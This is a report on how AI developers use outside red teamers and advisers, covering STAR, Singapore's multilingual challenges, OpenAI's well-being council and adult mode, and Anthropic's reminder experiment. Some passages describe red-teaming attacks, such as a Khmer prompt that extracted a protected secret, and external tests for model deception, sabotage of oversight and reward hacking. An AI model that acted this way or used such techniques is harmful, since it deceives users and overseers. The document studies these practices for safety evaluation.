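The crowdworkers also helped to decide what counted as harmful. At each turn of a conversation, they saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, and Anthropic left the definition of "harmful" to them. It used their choices to train a program that scored replies, then used the scores to make other versions of the assistant safer. Few advisers have influenced a model so directly. But if none of the workers recognised an insult based on caste, they had no reason to pick the reply containing it, and the program could not learn from them that it was an insult.

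OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to red-team GPT-4, which came out in 2023. In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI acknowledged that these experts tended to have advanced education or industry experience, and typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Britain. It thought this had probably influenced how the experts interpreted risks and how they tested the model's politics and values.

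OpenAI relies on a few specialist organisations to test for the gravest dangers. The company said in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, that it had worked with the American and British governments' AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, a security firm with Israeli founders. Outside assessors received early versions and release candidates of its o3 model. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of whether the model could deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work or carry out cyberattacks. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of strategic deception and sabotage for the July 2026 system card of GPT-5.6 (Sol).

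The four organisations that OpenAI admitted to its offices in November 2026 come from two countries. METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, have their main offices in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Apollo Research began in London. Counting by headquarters, the United States has 75% of the places and a parity ratio of about 18, much like OpenAI's well-being council. The people doing the work may be more varied in nationality.

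This concentration matters less for some of the assessors' tasks than for others. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the means of controlling them, which would be dangerous in any country. Transluce has six weeks to check how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. Manipulation depends more on place. If a chatbot tells users that refusing a request would shame their parents, it may put much more pressure on some users in Seoul than on most in San Francisco. Someone familiar with that kind of pressure might notice that a test omits it.

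Some organisers have opened red-teaming to the public. In September and October 2024, Humane Intelligence and the standards agency NIST ran an exercise as part of a pilot called ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI). Any adult living in the United States could enrol, and 457 people did (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, 2025). Participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food, a travel planner invent facts and a film guide reveal spoilers. The organisers then picked a team from the 30 highest scorers for an exercise at a security conference.

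Open enrolment can attract people a company would not have thought to invite, including immigrants who know other countries well. But the three tasks gave them few chances to use that knowledge, since what counts as a spoiler, for example, does not depend on where the viewer grew up. Picking the highest scorers also favours skill at the set tasks over unusual knowledge. Kennedy and colleagues believe that such exercises bring in the diversity of a whole country, but they do not compare the faults this group found with those a professional team would have found.

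### Local testers with someone else's list

Hiring red teamers who live in a country doesn't ensure that they look for the harms that matter there. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. Most worked for technology companies or universities, and only two were women. Several had little say in what they tested.

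One tester, a crisis management specialist, helped test a government chatbot. He worked from a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor public opinion, and tried to make the chatbot repeat them. Another tester checked the comments that a social media company's AI wrote under users' posts. His team of four divided up a list of keywords and discussed only those. These testers presumably knew a lot about Chinese users, but their instructions gave them little reason to use that knowledge.

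An engineer at an online shop said that the company aimed to be the second-worst in its industry on AI safety, because regulators would go after the worst company and safer systems annoyed customers. Ren and colleagues asked interviewees whom they were trying to protect and got vague, varied answers, such as teenagers, people who believe things easily, or "only consumers". Few interviewees had used user research to decide what to test.

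Local experts could be wrong about local users too. A company building a therapy chatbot consulted psychologists, who suggested standard questionnaires. These work well in a clinic, but users found them confusing or irritating when an AI asked the questions, and the company shortened them. The psychologists were presumably Chinese themselves, but they did not know how users would react, and the company learned this by watching people use the product.

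Testers who found serious faults could meet resistance. Eleven interviewees said that red teaming began only after developers had built the software, when a fundamental flaw was expensive to fix. One team found that it could switch off the sensors feeding an AI weather forecaster, and managers furiously ordered the team to stop. On a government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers defending the system.

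The interviews do not show that Chinese companies are worse at this than American ones. Ren and colleagues found interviewees partly through personal contacts, more than half of the interviewees had been doing the work for under a year, and the study had no comparison group abroad. Kallina and colleagues' interviewees described similar commercial pressures. But the Chinese cases do suggest that a company gains little from recruiting testers in Jakarta or Nairobi if it asks them to stick to a list written in California.

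### Attackers and raters in the STAR experiment

Red teaming involves two jobs that people often treat as one. An attacker tries to make the model misbehave, and a rater judges whether it did. A person's background could affect either job without affecting the other. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes a January 2024 experiment in which Google DeepMind tested for both effects.

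The researchers had 225 red teamers hold 8,360 conversations with one of the company's models. A program generated each set of instructions by combining up to five elements: the rule to break, how aggressive to be, what kind of user to imitate, a topic of the attacker's choice and, for rules on hate speech and stereotypes, a group to target. Each group combined a race and a gender, such as Black women. Members of the targeted group made half of these attacks.

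Two raters then judged whether the model had broken the assigned rule, on a four-point scale from "definitely" to "definitely not". If their ratings differed by two or more points, a third person read their reasons and gave another rating. Raters normally belonged to the targeted group, but the researchers also had outsiders rate some conversations for comparison. The table's p-values give the probability of seeing a gap at least as large if group membership made no difference.

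| Measure | Members of the targeted group | Other people | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Attacks that broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |
| Conversations that raters flagged for hate speech | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Conversations that raters flagged for stereotypes | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |

Members of a group were not significantly better than non-members at making the model attack that group. They were slightly worse at getting it to break the assigned rule, though chance could easily explain the difference, and slightly better at getting it to break any rule. The second result may reflect how they judged the model's responses more than their skill at attacking it, because raters assessed only the assigned rule and the attackers themselves recorded other breaches.

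Raters' group membership made a difference for the hate speech rule but not clearly for the stereotype rule. With the two rules combined, group members flagged 45% of conversations. The paper reports 30% for outsiders in its text but 38% or 39% in its tables. The table figures are much closer to the outsiders' rates for each rule, so the smaller gap is safer to cite.

The finding about attackers is weaker evidence against the knowledge argument than it looks. Every attacker received a rule to break and a group to target, so the experiment measured how well they could produce harms Google had already listed. It could not show whether a Black woman choosing her own target would have thought of a harm that nobody at Google had considered. Weidinger and colleagues also expected attacks by group members to resemble real abuse more closely, which a success rate does not measure.

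### Harsher ratings and better ratings

A rater who flags more conversations may be noticing harms that others miss, or may object more readily. Suppose that 40 of 100 conversations are truly hateful and three people each rate all 100.

| Rater | Hateful conversations flagged (of 40) | Harmless conversations flagged (of 60) | Total flagged | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 33 | 8 | 41 | 15 |
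| Perceptive group member | 39 | 11 | 50 | 12 |
| Strict group member | 30 | 20 | 50 | 30 |

The perceptive and strict group members each flag 50 conversations and the outsider flags 41, the same rates as in STAR. The perceptive member makes fewer mistakes than the outsider, while the strict member makes twice as many. STAR had no list of correct answers, so it is impossible to tell from its percentages whether perceptive or strict raters were more common.

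In their written reasons, group members were more likely to object to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes, which praise a group for a supposed shared trait. Outsiders more often objected when the user said something offensive and the model failed to challenge it. They also seemed more willing to excuse a reply because it included a disclaimer. The two sets of raters seem to have noticed partly different things, since group members would have flagged more of everything if they had only been stricter. However, this is based on the researchers' reading of a sample, not on a count.

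It may be impossible to write a list of correct answers for hate speech. If part of the harm is the offence that members of a group take, their reactions are evidence of that harm. Weidinger and colleagues take roughly this view, arguing that judgements from the affected group are more legitimate as well as more informed. A company could then check its raters against a survey of the whole group, because two Hispanic raters may be unusually strict or tolerant. Other questions do have correct answers. One rater accepted a claim that most Hispanics identify as Catholic, reasoning that it was true, but by 2022 the Pew Research Center put the share among Hispanic adults in the United States at 43%.

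All the participants in STAR lived in the United States and wrote in English, so it is evidence about race and gender in one country. Differences between countries could be larger. White and Black Americans grow up with much of the same television and news and know many of the stereotypes about each other, which may be why people outside a targeted group attacked the model as successfully as members of that group. An American asked to make a model insult a particular Nigerian ethnic group would often not know the stereotypes about it.

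### How much the instructions matter

STAR also suggests that what organisers ask for can change the results more than who takes part. Weidinger and colleagues used software to sort conversations by topic. The conversations came from four collections: their own, Anthropic's from 2022, a public contest at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, and complaints from ordinary users who had flagged a Google model's reply. Each collection supplied about 3,200 to 4,000 conversations.

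| Topic | STAR | Anthropic, 2022 | DEF CON, 2023 | Flagged by ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racism | 16% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Medicine and wellness | 14% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Account passwords and security | below 1% | below 1% | 12% | 3% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1% | below 1% | below 1% | 30% |

Anthropic and Google both recruited in the United States, but racism was eight times as common a topic in Google's exercise, at least partly because Google told people to test for it. The models and dates also differed. The last row shows that nearly a third of users' complaints concerned ordinary advice and recommendations, which all three red teams almost ignored. That should concern anyone who relies on red teams, whatever their nationality.

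### People who test for insults to themselves

A study in South Korea examined a prejudice that an American red team would probably never have tested for. *Jibangdae* is a derogatory word for universities outside the Seoul area, whose graduates face discrimination in hiring and dating. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 students and graduates of such universities to spend 45 minutes making chatbots express the stereotype, and most chose ChatGPT.

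The participants made 82 attacks and judged that 52 had succeeded, 16 had failed and 14 were unclear. Many drew on their own lives. One private tutor, who had heard that parents in some districts wanted only tutors from prestigious universities, asked the chatbot to play a parent who interviews a *jibangdae* graduate for a tutoring job and then mocks the applicant to a friend. Another participant tried scenarios set in a job interview, an online forum and a blind date in turn. Participants also objected to replies that treated discrimination as a fact of life and advised them to work harder. An outsider might have read these replies as friendly encouragement.

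These attacks show that people can turn their experience of discrimination into specific, realistic tests. No outsiders took part, so the study could not test whether they would have done worse. The researchers had chosen the stereotype in advance and supplied optional attack templates. Participants also rated their own success. Those more sensitive to bias reported more successful attacks, but they may have been quicker to call a reply harmful.

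Kim and colleagues measured participants' mood before and after the task. Distress rose by about 1.1 times the standard deviation of the individual changes, which psychologists count as a large effect. Participants became more conscious of the stigma attached to their universities and thought less well of their group, but their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five participants whose reactions worried them. One said that because a chatbot learns from so many people, its insults felt as if "the whole world is speaking to me".

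The researchers took unusual care to protect participants. They turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, had a trained observer watch for distress, and let anyone stop early on full pay. Most participants said the experience was worthwhile despite the distress, and 14 of the 20 wanted more time. The researchers did not check on them weeks later, and without a control group it is unclear how much of the distress came from insults to participants' own group and how much from reading unpleasant text for 45 minutes.

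Anthropic's crowdworkers, a rough comparison group, enjoyed the work and did not suffer significant negative emotions, according to Ganguli and colleagues. They could choose subjects they felt comfortable with, whereas the Korean testers had to provoke insults about themselves. In China, Ren and colleagues report, one company gradually moved its women testers onto AI-generated pornography after men complained or left. A company that assigns testers to harms that concern them personally should therefore expect to pay them for the emotional strain as well as their time. Kim and colleagues paid $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, or $15 to $19 an hour.

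Together with STAR, this suggests dividing the work. If members of a group are no better than outsiders at carrying out a known attack, outsiders can do most of the attacking. Members could instead name the stereotypes worth testing before the exercise and judge the replies afterwards, tasks where their background seems to matter more. They would still have to read insults when judging, but would not have to spend time trying to make the model produce them.

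### Singapore's tests across Asia

The largest cross-border exercise among these took place in Singapore in late 2024. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, organised it with Humane Intelligence and partner institutes in nine countries: China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* reports that 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology attended in person. More than 300 people from seven countries joined online.

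The experts first agreed on the three kinds of bias that mattered most in each country. They started from the categories of an established American test, to which India's experts added caste. Local people thus changed what the exercise looked for, which STAR's design did not allow. The example is not very strong, since anyone who has read about India knows that caste matters.

The participants then tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya and AI Singapore's SEA-LION, writing as ordinary users rather than attackers. In half a day they collected 1,335 biased replies, about 25 per person, and 86% of these took only one message. Gender accounted for 26%, race, religion and ethnicity for 23%, geography and national identity for 23%, and social class for 19%. Flattering questions worked especially well. For example, a model would answer when asked which South Korean province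 had the prettiest people. This matches the STAR raters' complaints about "positive" stereotypes, but some people would consider such an answer harmless, so the results depend heavily on the threshold for harm.

Testers can disagree with the people who check their work. In the online part of the challenge, organisers confirmed faults in 1,887 of 3,104 submissions, according to Campaign Asia, and did not confirm the other 39% or so. Participants in the Korean study called 63% of their own attacks successful, and nobody outside the study checked them.

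Testers found 69.4% of the biased replies in regional languages and 30.6% in English. According to the University of Tokyo (2024), which sent some of Japan's six participants, one two-hour session was in English only, and another of the same length allowed both English and the testers' own languages. If testers used only their own languages in the mixed session, they found biased replies about 2.3 times as fast in those languages as in English. If they also used some English in that session, the difference in speed was larger.

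Part of this may be due to the testers rather than the models. IMDA warns that testers' command of each language influenced the result, and a Vietnamese sociologist may write better questions in Vietnamese. Testers could also have done better in their second session because of practice.

IMDA hoped that developers would use the findings to strengthen their safeguards, but its summary describes no change that any of the four made. IMDA planned to follow up itself, chiefly by turning the results into automated tests, because human red teaming takes so much time and money. It also mentioned that an Indian government programme wanted to run a similar exercise in more languages. The challenge's public record therefore documents the testers' findings well, but it is not evidence that the testers influenced Anthropic, Meta or Cohere.

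### Separating language from culture

A second challenge in 2026 shows how much language alone can affect what red-teamers find. More than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tried to extract secret information from simulated apps. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes one participant who tested the same app in English and in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia. Extracting the secret took over an hour and 58 techniques in English, but in Khmer the app revealed it at once when asked whether it knew any special words.

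IMDA suggests that the app had learned from too little Khmer text to recognise "special words" as a reference to the protected information. One person's experience is weak evidence, and an hour spent attacking the English version may have helped the tester. Finding this fault required no knowledge of Cambodian customs, so a Khmer speaker who grew up in Long Beach, California, could have found it just as easily. A company that discovers such a fault after hiring testers in Phnom Penh may wrongly credit their cultural knowledge rather than their ability to speak Khmer.

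Fixed tests can partly separate a model's grasp of a language from its knowledge of a culture. A request for bomb-making instructions translated into Thai mainly tests the model's grasp of Thai, while an English prompt about an insult that only Thais would recognise mainly tests its knowledge of Thailand. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test for Southeast Asia, covers both linguistic and cultural competence, and its results show that models still struggle with risks that depend on cultural nuance. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025) examines harmful conversation, biased answers and toxic writing in Singapore's less widely supported languages. But fixed tests can't show what a new group of testers would have thought of.

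An experiment with people could do this by varying language and background separately. Suppose a company wants to find faults that matter to users in Mexico. It recruits 100 bilingual testers from Mexico and 100 from Spain, and tells a randomly chosen half of each group to write in English and the rest in Spanish. Everyone gets the same time, pay and instructions. The company then counts the distinct faults that each set of 50 people finds. The results might look like this:

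| Testers | Writing in English | Writing in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| From Mexico | 14 faults | 26 faults |
| From Spain | 8 faults | 20 faults |

In this invented example, testers from both countries find 12 more faults in Spanish than in English, and Mexicans find six more than Spaniards in either language. A company that compared only Mexicans writing in Spanish with Spaniards writing in English would find a gap of 18 faults and might attribute all of it to culture. Singapore's first challenge varied the language but had no outsiders testing for the same biases. STAR compared members of a group with outsiders, but in only one language and one country.

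The effects of speaking the language and living in the country can never be separated perfectly. For example, knowing that *coger* is an everyday verb for "take" in Spain but a vulgar word for sex in Mexico is knowledge of both a language and a place. The design could still show whether most of the benefit comes from speaking the language or from living in the country. A company can often find speakers of the language among immigrants near its own offices.

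Half the testers in each group should choose their own subjects, because the argument for local testers is that they find harms missing from the company's list. The most useful result would then be the number of confirmed faults that only one group found. The people who confirm the faults should not know who reported them. They should include both Mexicans and people from elsewhere, so that the company can see whether a fault is serious to users in Mexico or only to the tester who reported it.

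Judging would be the expensive part, and AI can do only some of it. The AI safety institutes or equivalent offices of eight countries, including Kenya, and the European Union compared automated judges with human ones in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) recommends checking an automated judge by varying the model, the wording of its instructions and their language. Singapore's institute ran the tests in all ten languages, so a developer could probably run them from one office too, but it would still need speakers of each language to check whether the automated judge was right.

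Developers could also study the red-teaming exercises they have already run. If OpenAI kept records of which GPT-4o red teamer reported each fault, in what language and under what instructions, it could count how many faults were found only by testers from a single country. Testers would have to agree to this analysis, and the comparison would be rough because OpenAI presumably did not assign tasks at random.

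## Whether AI companies follow their advisers

Advisers and testers can improve a product only if the company acts on what they tell it. The table uses the four levels to rate the evidence on whether they influenced six recent decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Decision | Sought advice | Advice on record | Moved as advised | Moved because of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erotic chats in ChatGPT | Yes, but after announcing the plan | In press reports | Yes, two months later | Unknown |
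| Alerts to parents of teenagers in distress | Yes | OpenAI's summary | OpenAI says so | OpenAI says so |
| Trusted contacts for adults in distress | Yes | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| ChatGPT's replies to people in distress | Yes | Partly, but unpublished | Yes, by OpenAI's measurements | Probably, but by an unknown amount |
| Notes on warning signs in earlier chats | Yes | Topics only | OpenAI says so | OpenAI says so |
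| A reminder tool for Claude | Yes | Anthropic's summary | Yes, in an experiment | Anthropic says so |

### The "adult mode" case

OpenAI announced its eight-member well-being council on October 14, 2025. Hours later, Sam Altman wrote on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. The council had first met only the week before, so it had little time to shape the plan. Altman's post surprised OpenAI's employees, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman answered critics by saying OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and comparing the plan to how society treats R-rated films.

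In January 2026 OpenAI briefed the council on the feature by then called "adult mode". All eight members reportedly opposed it. They argued that erotic chats could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, and that minors would find ways to access them. One member, referring to people who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had told the council it would go ahead anyway. On Arnstein's ladder this is closer to informing, the third rung, than to consultation.

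An objection from inside the company is harder to interpret. TechRadar reported that Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy at OpenAI, lost her job soon after raising concerns about adult mode. OpenAI said it dismissed her over an allegation of discrimination, not because of those concerns. Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false".

OpenAI first planned to launch adult mode in December 2025, and then in the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch again, telling Android Authority (2026) that it wanted to work on things that mattered to more users. In mid-March The Wall Street Journal still expected a launch in about a month, according to Futurism. On March 26, news broke that OpenAI had shelved adult mode indefinitely. The company told the Financial Times that it first wanted long-term research on the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachments.

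The advisers were only one of several possible causes:

- **Investors.** Some asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which suggests that this may have been the decisive objection. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) adds that investors were alarmed when Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexual images of children.
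- **Employees.** Some doubted that erotica fitted OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity. Others warned of compulsive use and of chats replacing real relationships.
- **Age checks.** OpenAI guessed users' ages from their behaviour, and at times it took about 12% of minors for adults. With around 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be 12 million teenagers.
- **Training.** Models that learned from sexual material also produced scenes involving incest and bestiality, which engineers found hard to filter out.
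- **Legal risk.** At least eight lawsuits alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) also mentions a federal inquiry into how chatbots affect children.
- **Strategy.** OpenAI closed its video app, Sora, in the same week and wanted to concentrate on its core products.

News reports differ on whether the advisers belong on this list. The Next Web mentions them in its headline, while The Star's *OpenAI indefinitely pauses plans to release erotic chatbot, FT says* (2026), a Reuters story, mentions only employees and investors.

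The council's advice alone did not stop the plan, which OpenAI kept for two months after all eight members opposed it. Their advice was presumably the same in March as in January, so something else must explain why OpenAI changed its mind when it did. Publicity may have contributed, since the "sexy suicide coach" warning became public in mid-March, when OpenAI was already under pressure from investors and courts. If so, the council's advice had more influence through news coverage than when members gave it in the meeting.

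OpenAI's stated reason for waiting is some evidence that the council had an effect, because emotional attachment was the council's first objection, but employees had raised a similar concern. The age-check failures also confirmed the council's warning about minors, though engineers could have measured the error rate without advisers. The case therefore reaches the third level of evidence but not the fourth.

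Adult mode still had no launch date in September 2026, and ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). The council continued to work with OpenAI after the dispute. One member, Mathilde Cerioli, spoke about teenagers' safety at an OpenAI event in October, according to Langreo's *At OpenAI Forum, Discussion Focuses on Stronger Teen Safety Measures* (2026). If OpenAI revives the plan, outsiders can check whether it has published the promised research and whether it consulted the council before announcing the plan this time.

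### Parental alerts and trusted contacts

OpenAI has more readily credited its advisers with smaller changes. It says that they influenced the tone of its alerts to parents, and that individual council members helped it decide which parental controls to build first. This advice was easy to follow because the company had already decided to build the controls.

Following advice also does not guarantee a safe product. In August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers and extended the parental alerts to eating disorders (Elgan, 2026, *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*). Two months later Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, tested the teen version, found that it failed in five key areas, and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). The rating covers the whole product,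 so the advice on alerts may still have been good.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a related feature that lets adult users name someone for OpenAI to alert if the user seems to be in danger of self-harm. When software detects a serious risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start that conversation. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that the risk is serious, OpenAI sends the contact a short message saying that self-harm came up, without quoting the chat.

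OpenAI credits the council, its physician network and the American Psychological Association with guidance on the feature. Munmun De Choudhury, a council member, praised it as "a step forward to human empowerment", but her praise doesn't show whether the council proposed the feature, improved it or simply approved it. Again, the lawsuits may have prompted the feature instead. OpenAI's February post announcing that the feature was coming also described how a court had combined several mental health cases against the company.

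Advisers from countries where attempted suicide is a crime might have warned OpenAI that frightened friends might call the police. OpenAI avoids part of this problem by letting users choose the contact. The only national difference in its announcement is that contacts in South Korea must be at least 19 instead of 18, which OpenAI could have learned from a lawyer without consulting expert advisers.

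### Clinicians and replies to people in distress

The best evidence that advisers changed a model comes from OpenAI's physician network. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors from the network helped with an October 2025 update to GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), they wrote ideal replies to prompts about mental health, analysed the model's answers, rated the safety of different models and commented on the company's general approach. OpenAI then measured the results in three ways.

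| Subject of the conversation | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | Replies that met OpenAI's standards in automated tests, before and after | Estimated fall in substandard replies in everyday use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 39% | 27% → 92% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77% → 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 42% | 50% → 97% | 80% |

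The clinicians reviewed about 1,800 replies to difficult conversations. Their figures are the most independent of the three because people judged the replies, but they compare the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o, an older model that differed in many other ways. The other two columns are a fairer test of the update because they compare the updated GPT-5 with the August version. But they rely on OpenAI's own definitions of a good reply, and the company made other changes at the same time.

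To isolate the clinicians' contribution, OpenAI would have to train the same model twice, once with their material and once without it. Even without that comparison, some influence is likely, because a clinician who writes an ideal answer can influence the product much more directly than a council member who gives an opinion at a meeting.

Clinicians often disagreed about what a good reply looked like. When several of them rated the same answer as desirable or undesirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time, but some of that agreement would be expected by chance. If clinicians call half of all replies undesirable, raters choosing at random at the same rate would agree 50% of the time, so 74%, the midpoint of the range, is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If they call only a fifth undesirable, random raters would agree 68% of the time, so 74% is just under a fifth of the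 way from chance to perfect agreement.

Some of this disagreement could be geographic. One of OpenAI's aims was for ChatGPT to avoid affirming "ungrounded beliefs" that may be connected with mental distress. In a published example, a user thinks that passing aircraft are stealing their thoughts, and ChatGPT gently replies that nothing can do that, a response that psychiatrists in any country would probably approve of. Other cases are more dependent on culture, because the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis does not normally count a belief as a delusion if it is ordinary in the person's culture. A user who reports advice from a dead grandmother may be ill, or may be describing something ordinary in their community. Clinicians in Accra and Chicago could therefore rate the same reply differently, but OpenAI has not published its ratings by country.

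Clinicians also advised OpenAI on the short notes it introduced in May 2026, which carry warning signs from one conversation to the next so that ChatGPT can recognise a dangerous request that looks harmless by itself. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) says that experts in suicide prevention and forensic psychology helped decide when to create a note, how much of the past to include and how long to use it. Safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. These figures measure the new system as a whole, so they do not show whether a different time limit would have worked as well or better.

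### Anthropic's reminder experiment

Anthropic credits one of its dialogues with the idea for an experiment. In a session with scholars of neuroscience and character formation, the discussion kept returning to how other people help a person behave well. A mentor, for example, can act as a kind of external conscience for someone under pressure to act against their values. To test whether a model could use something similar, Anthropic gave Claude a tool it could call during a task to get a brief reminder of its ethical commitments.

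Claude tended to call the tool just before actions with serious consequences, and often noted that it had a conflict of interest. Anthropic reported "markedly lower rates of misaligned behavior" on several internal tests, but gave no figures. The company did not yet know whether the improvement came from the reminder or simply from stopping to think, and it promised further results soon.

A third version of the experiment could separate these explanations. Alongside runs with no tool and runs with the reminder, Anthropic could give Claude a tool that returns an unrelated sentence. If this tool reduced misbehaviour as much as the reminder did, the pause would be the likely cause.

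The link between advice and action is clearer here than in most of the other cases, because Anthropic has described the conversation, the idea and the test. But the scholars influenced only the choice of an experiment, and a company gives up far less by running an experiment than by cancelling a product. Anthropic's researchers might also have thought of the idea without them, since asking a model to reflect before it acts is a common technique.

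### What participants in Anthropic's dialogues reported

Several people who attended the dialogues thought that Anthropic wanted to learn from them. About 15 Christian leaders went to a two-day meeting in San Francisco in late March 2026, where the subjects included how Claude should treat grieving users and whether an AI could be a "child of God". The Decoder's *Anthropic seeks advice from Christian leaders on Claude's moral and spiritual behavior* reports that two of them, the Catholic priest Brendan McGuire and the philosopher Meghan Sullivan, left convinced that the company's interest was genuine. In a Washington Post report also carried by Business Report (2026), Sullivan said that a year earlier she would not have described Anthropic as a company that cared about religious ethics.

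The University of Notre Dame's *Meghan Sullivan* quotes Sullivan as having left "skeptical that an artificial agent could attain actual moral virtue". Brian Green, a Catholic technology ethicist, found the staff sincere but thought they had blind spots. In the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Can AI be a 'Child of God'?*, Green says some of those invited had at first wondered whether Anthropic, then in a dispute with the Pentagon, was looking for political allies.

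The fullest account is *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026), by the New York Times reporter Elizabeth Dias and carried in the Salt Lake Tribune. Dias interviewed 20 religious and philosophical thinkers involved in the project. Anthropic had brought in dozens of scholars from around the world and required many to sign agreements not to reveal its unpublished research. Mois Navon, an Orthodox rabbi from Israel who wrote a dissertation on machine consciousness, noticed over dinner that the company's leaders spoke of Claude as "a conscious being".

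Dias found that many participants arrived sceptical that AI models might have feelings or awareness and left ready to take the question seriously, and a few were persuaded. In these meetings, the company also influenced its advisers. Their change of view may be a reasonable response to good evidence, but Anthropic chose the evidence they saw, and the confidentiality agreements make it hard for them to check it with outside colleagues.

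Participants can tell whether a researcher is listening, but they usually can't see whether their advice affects Claude's training. McGuire may have had more influence than most because, according to Brussels Signal (2026), McGuire contributed to drafting Claude's constitution. Anthropic has not marked which parts of the constitution, which is about 29,000 words long, came from outsiders.

Anthropic also controlled the agenda of these meetings, and critics have questioned what it asked. An essay from the Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships for technologists interested in philosophy, counts more than a dozen of the meetings and argues that they concentrated on what Claude should become. Because religious traditions have long experience of forming people's character, the essay says, Anthropic could have asked them which abilities Claude's users should keep. When the essay's author asked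 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark whether people think better after using Claude, Clark said the company had not measured this.

### Whether a wider panel would have advised differently

If the well-being council helped stop adult mode, a panel made up mostly of Americans influenced a product meant for users around the world. That would be evidence that advice can matter even when the advisers have no authority. It would not show that the panel's members came from enough countries, because nobody knows what a more international panel would have told OpenAI.

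Choosing panel members from more countries can improve a panel's advice but weaken its influence. A more international panel might have reached the same verdict for additional reasons. An Indonesian member might have pointed out that pornography is illegal in Indonesia, or asked whether the age checks worked as well in Indonesian as in English. But the panel might also have been less united, since a Danish psychologist might have thought that adults could decide for themselves. A divided panel would have been easier for OpenAI to overrule and less interesting to journalists.

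Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026) reports that Altman has said ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view". Eight experts cannot estimate that average, wherever they live. In the same article, an anthropologist warns that companies that draw on religion for this purpose may favour some traditions and distort others.

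To show whether advice had an effect, and whether advisers' countries made a difference, a company would have to publish several kinds of record.

| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| The plan or draft as it stood before the consultation, with its date | Whether anything changed afterwards |
| Each adviser's written opinion from before the group discussion, with the country where the adviser works | Whether people from different places gave different advice |
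| The company's reply to each recommendation, with its other reasons for the decision | Whether the company itself credits the advice |
| Clinicians' ratings of the same replies, grouped by country | Whether disagreement follows national lines |
| Answers to the same questions from a second panel in other countries | Whether a wider panel would have advised differently |

OpenAI may already have most of the fourth record. If clinicians in the same country agreed on 80% of replies but clinicians in different countries agreed on only 65%, the network's mix of countries would matter a good deal. If both figures were about 74%, adding countries would probably change little. Where a country has only one or two clinicians, OpenAI could publish regional figures to protect the clinicians' privacy.

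The second panel would provide the most direct answer, and OpenAI could recruit it cheaply from its physician network. OpenAI would need to give both panels the same briefing and collect their answers before either learned the other's. The best time to do this for adult mode has passed, because any clinician OpenAI asked today could already have read that the first panel unanimously opposed it.

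## What the trust and safety councils of social media platforms achieved

Social media companies have consulted outside panels for longer than AI companies, and they have tried designs that would be new to OpenAI or Anthropic. From 2016 to 2022, Twitter had a trust and safety council of outside organisations that advised it on harmful content and user safety. TikTok has separate councils for different regions. Meta's Oversight Board has members from around the world and can overrule the company on individual posts.

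### Twitter's council

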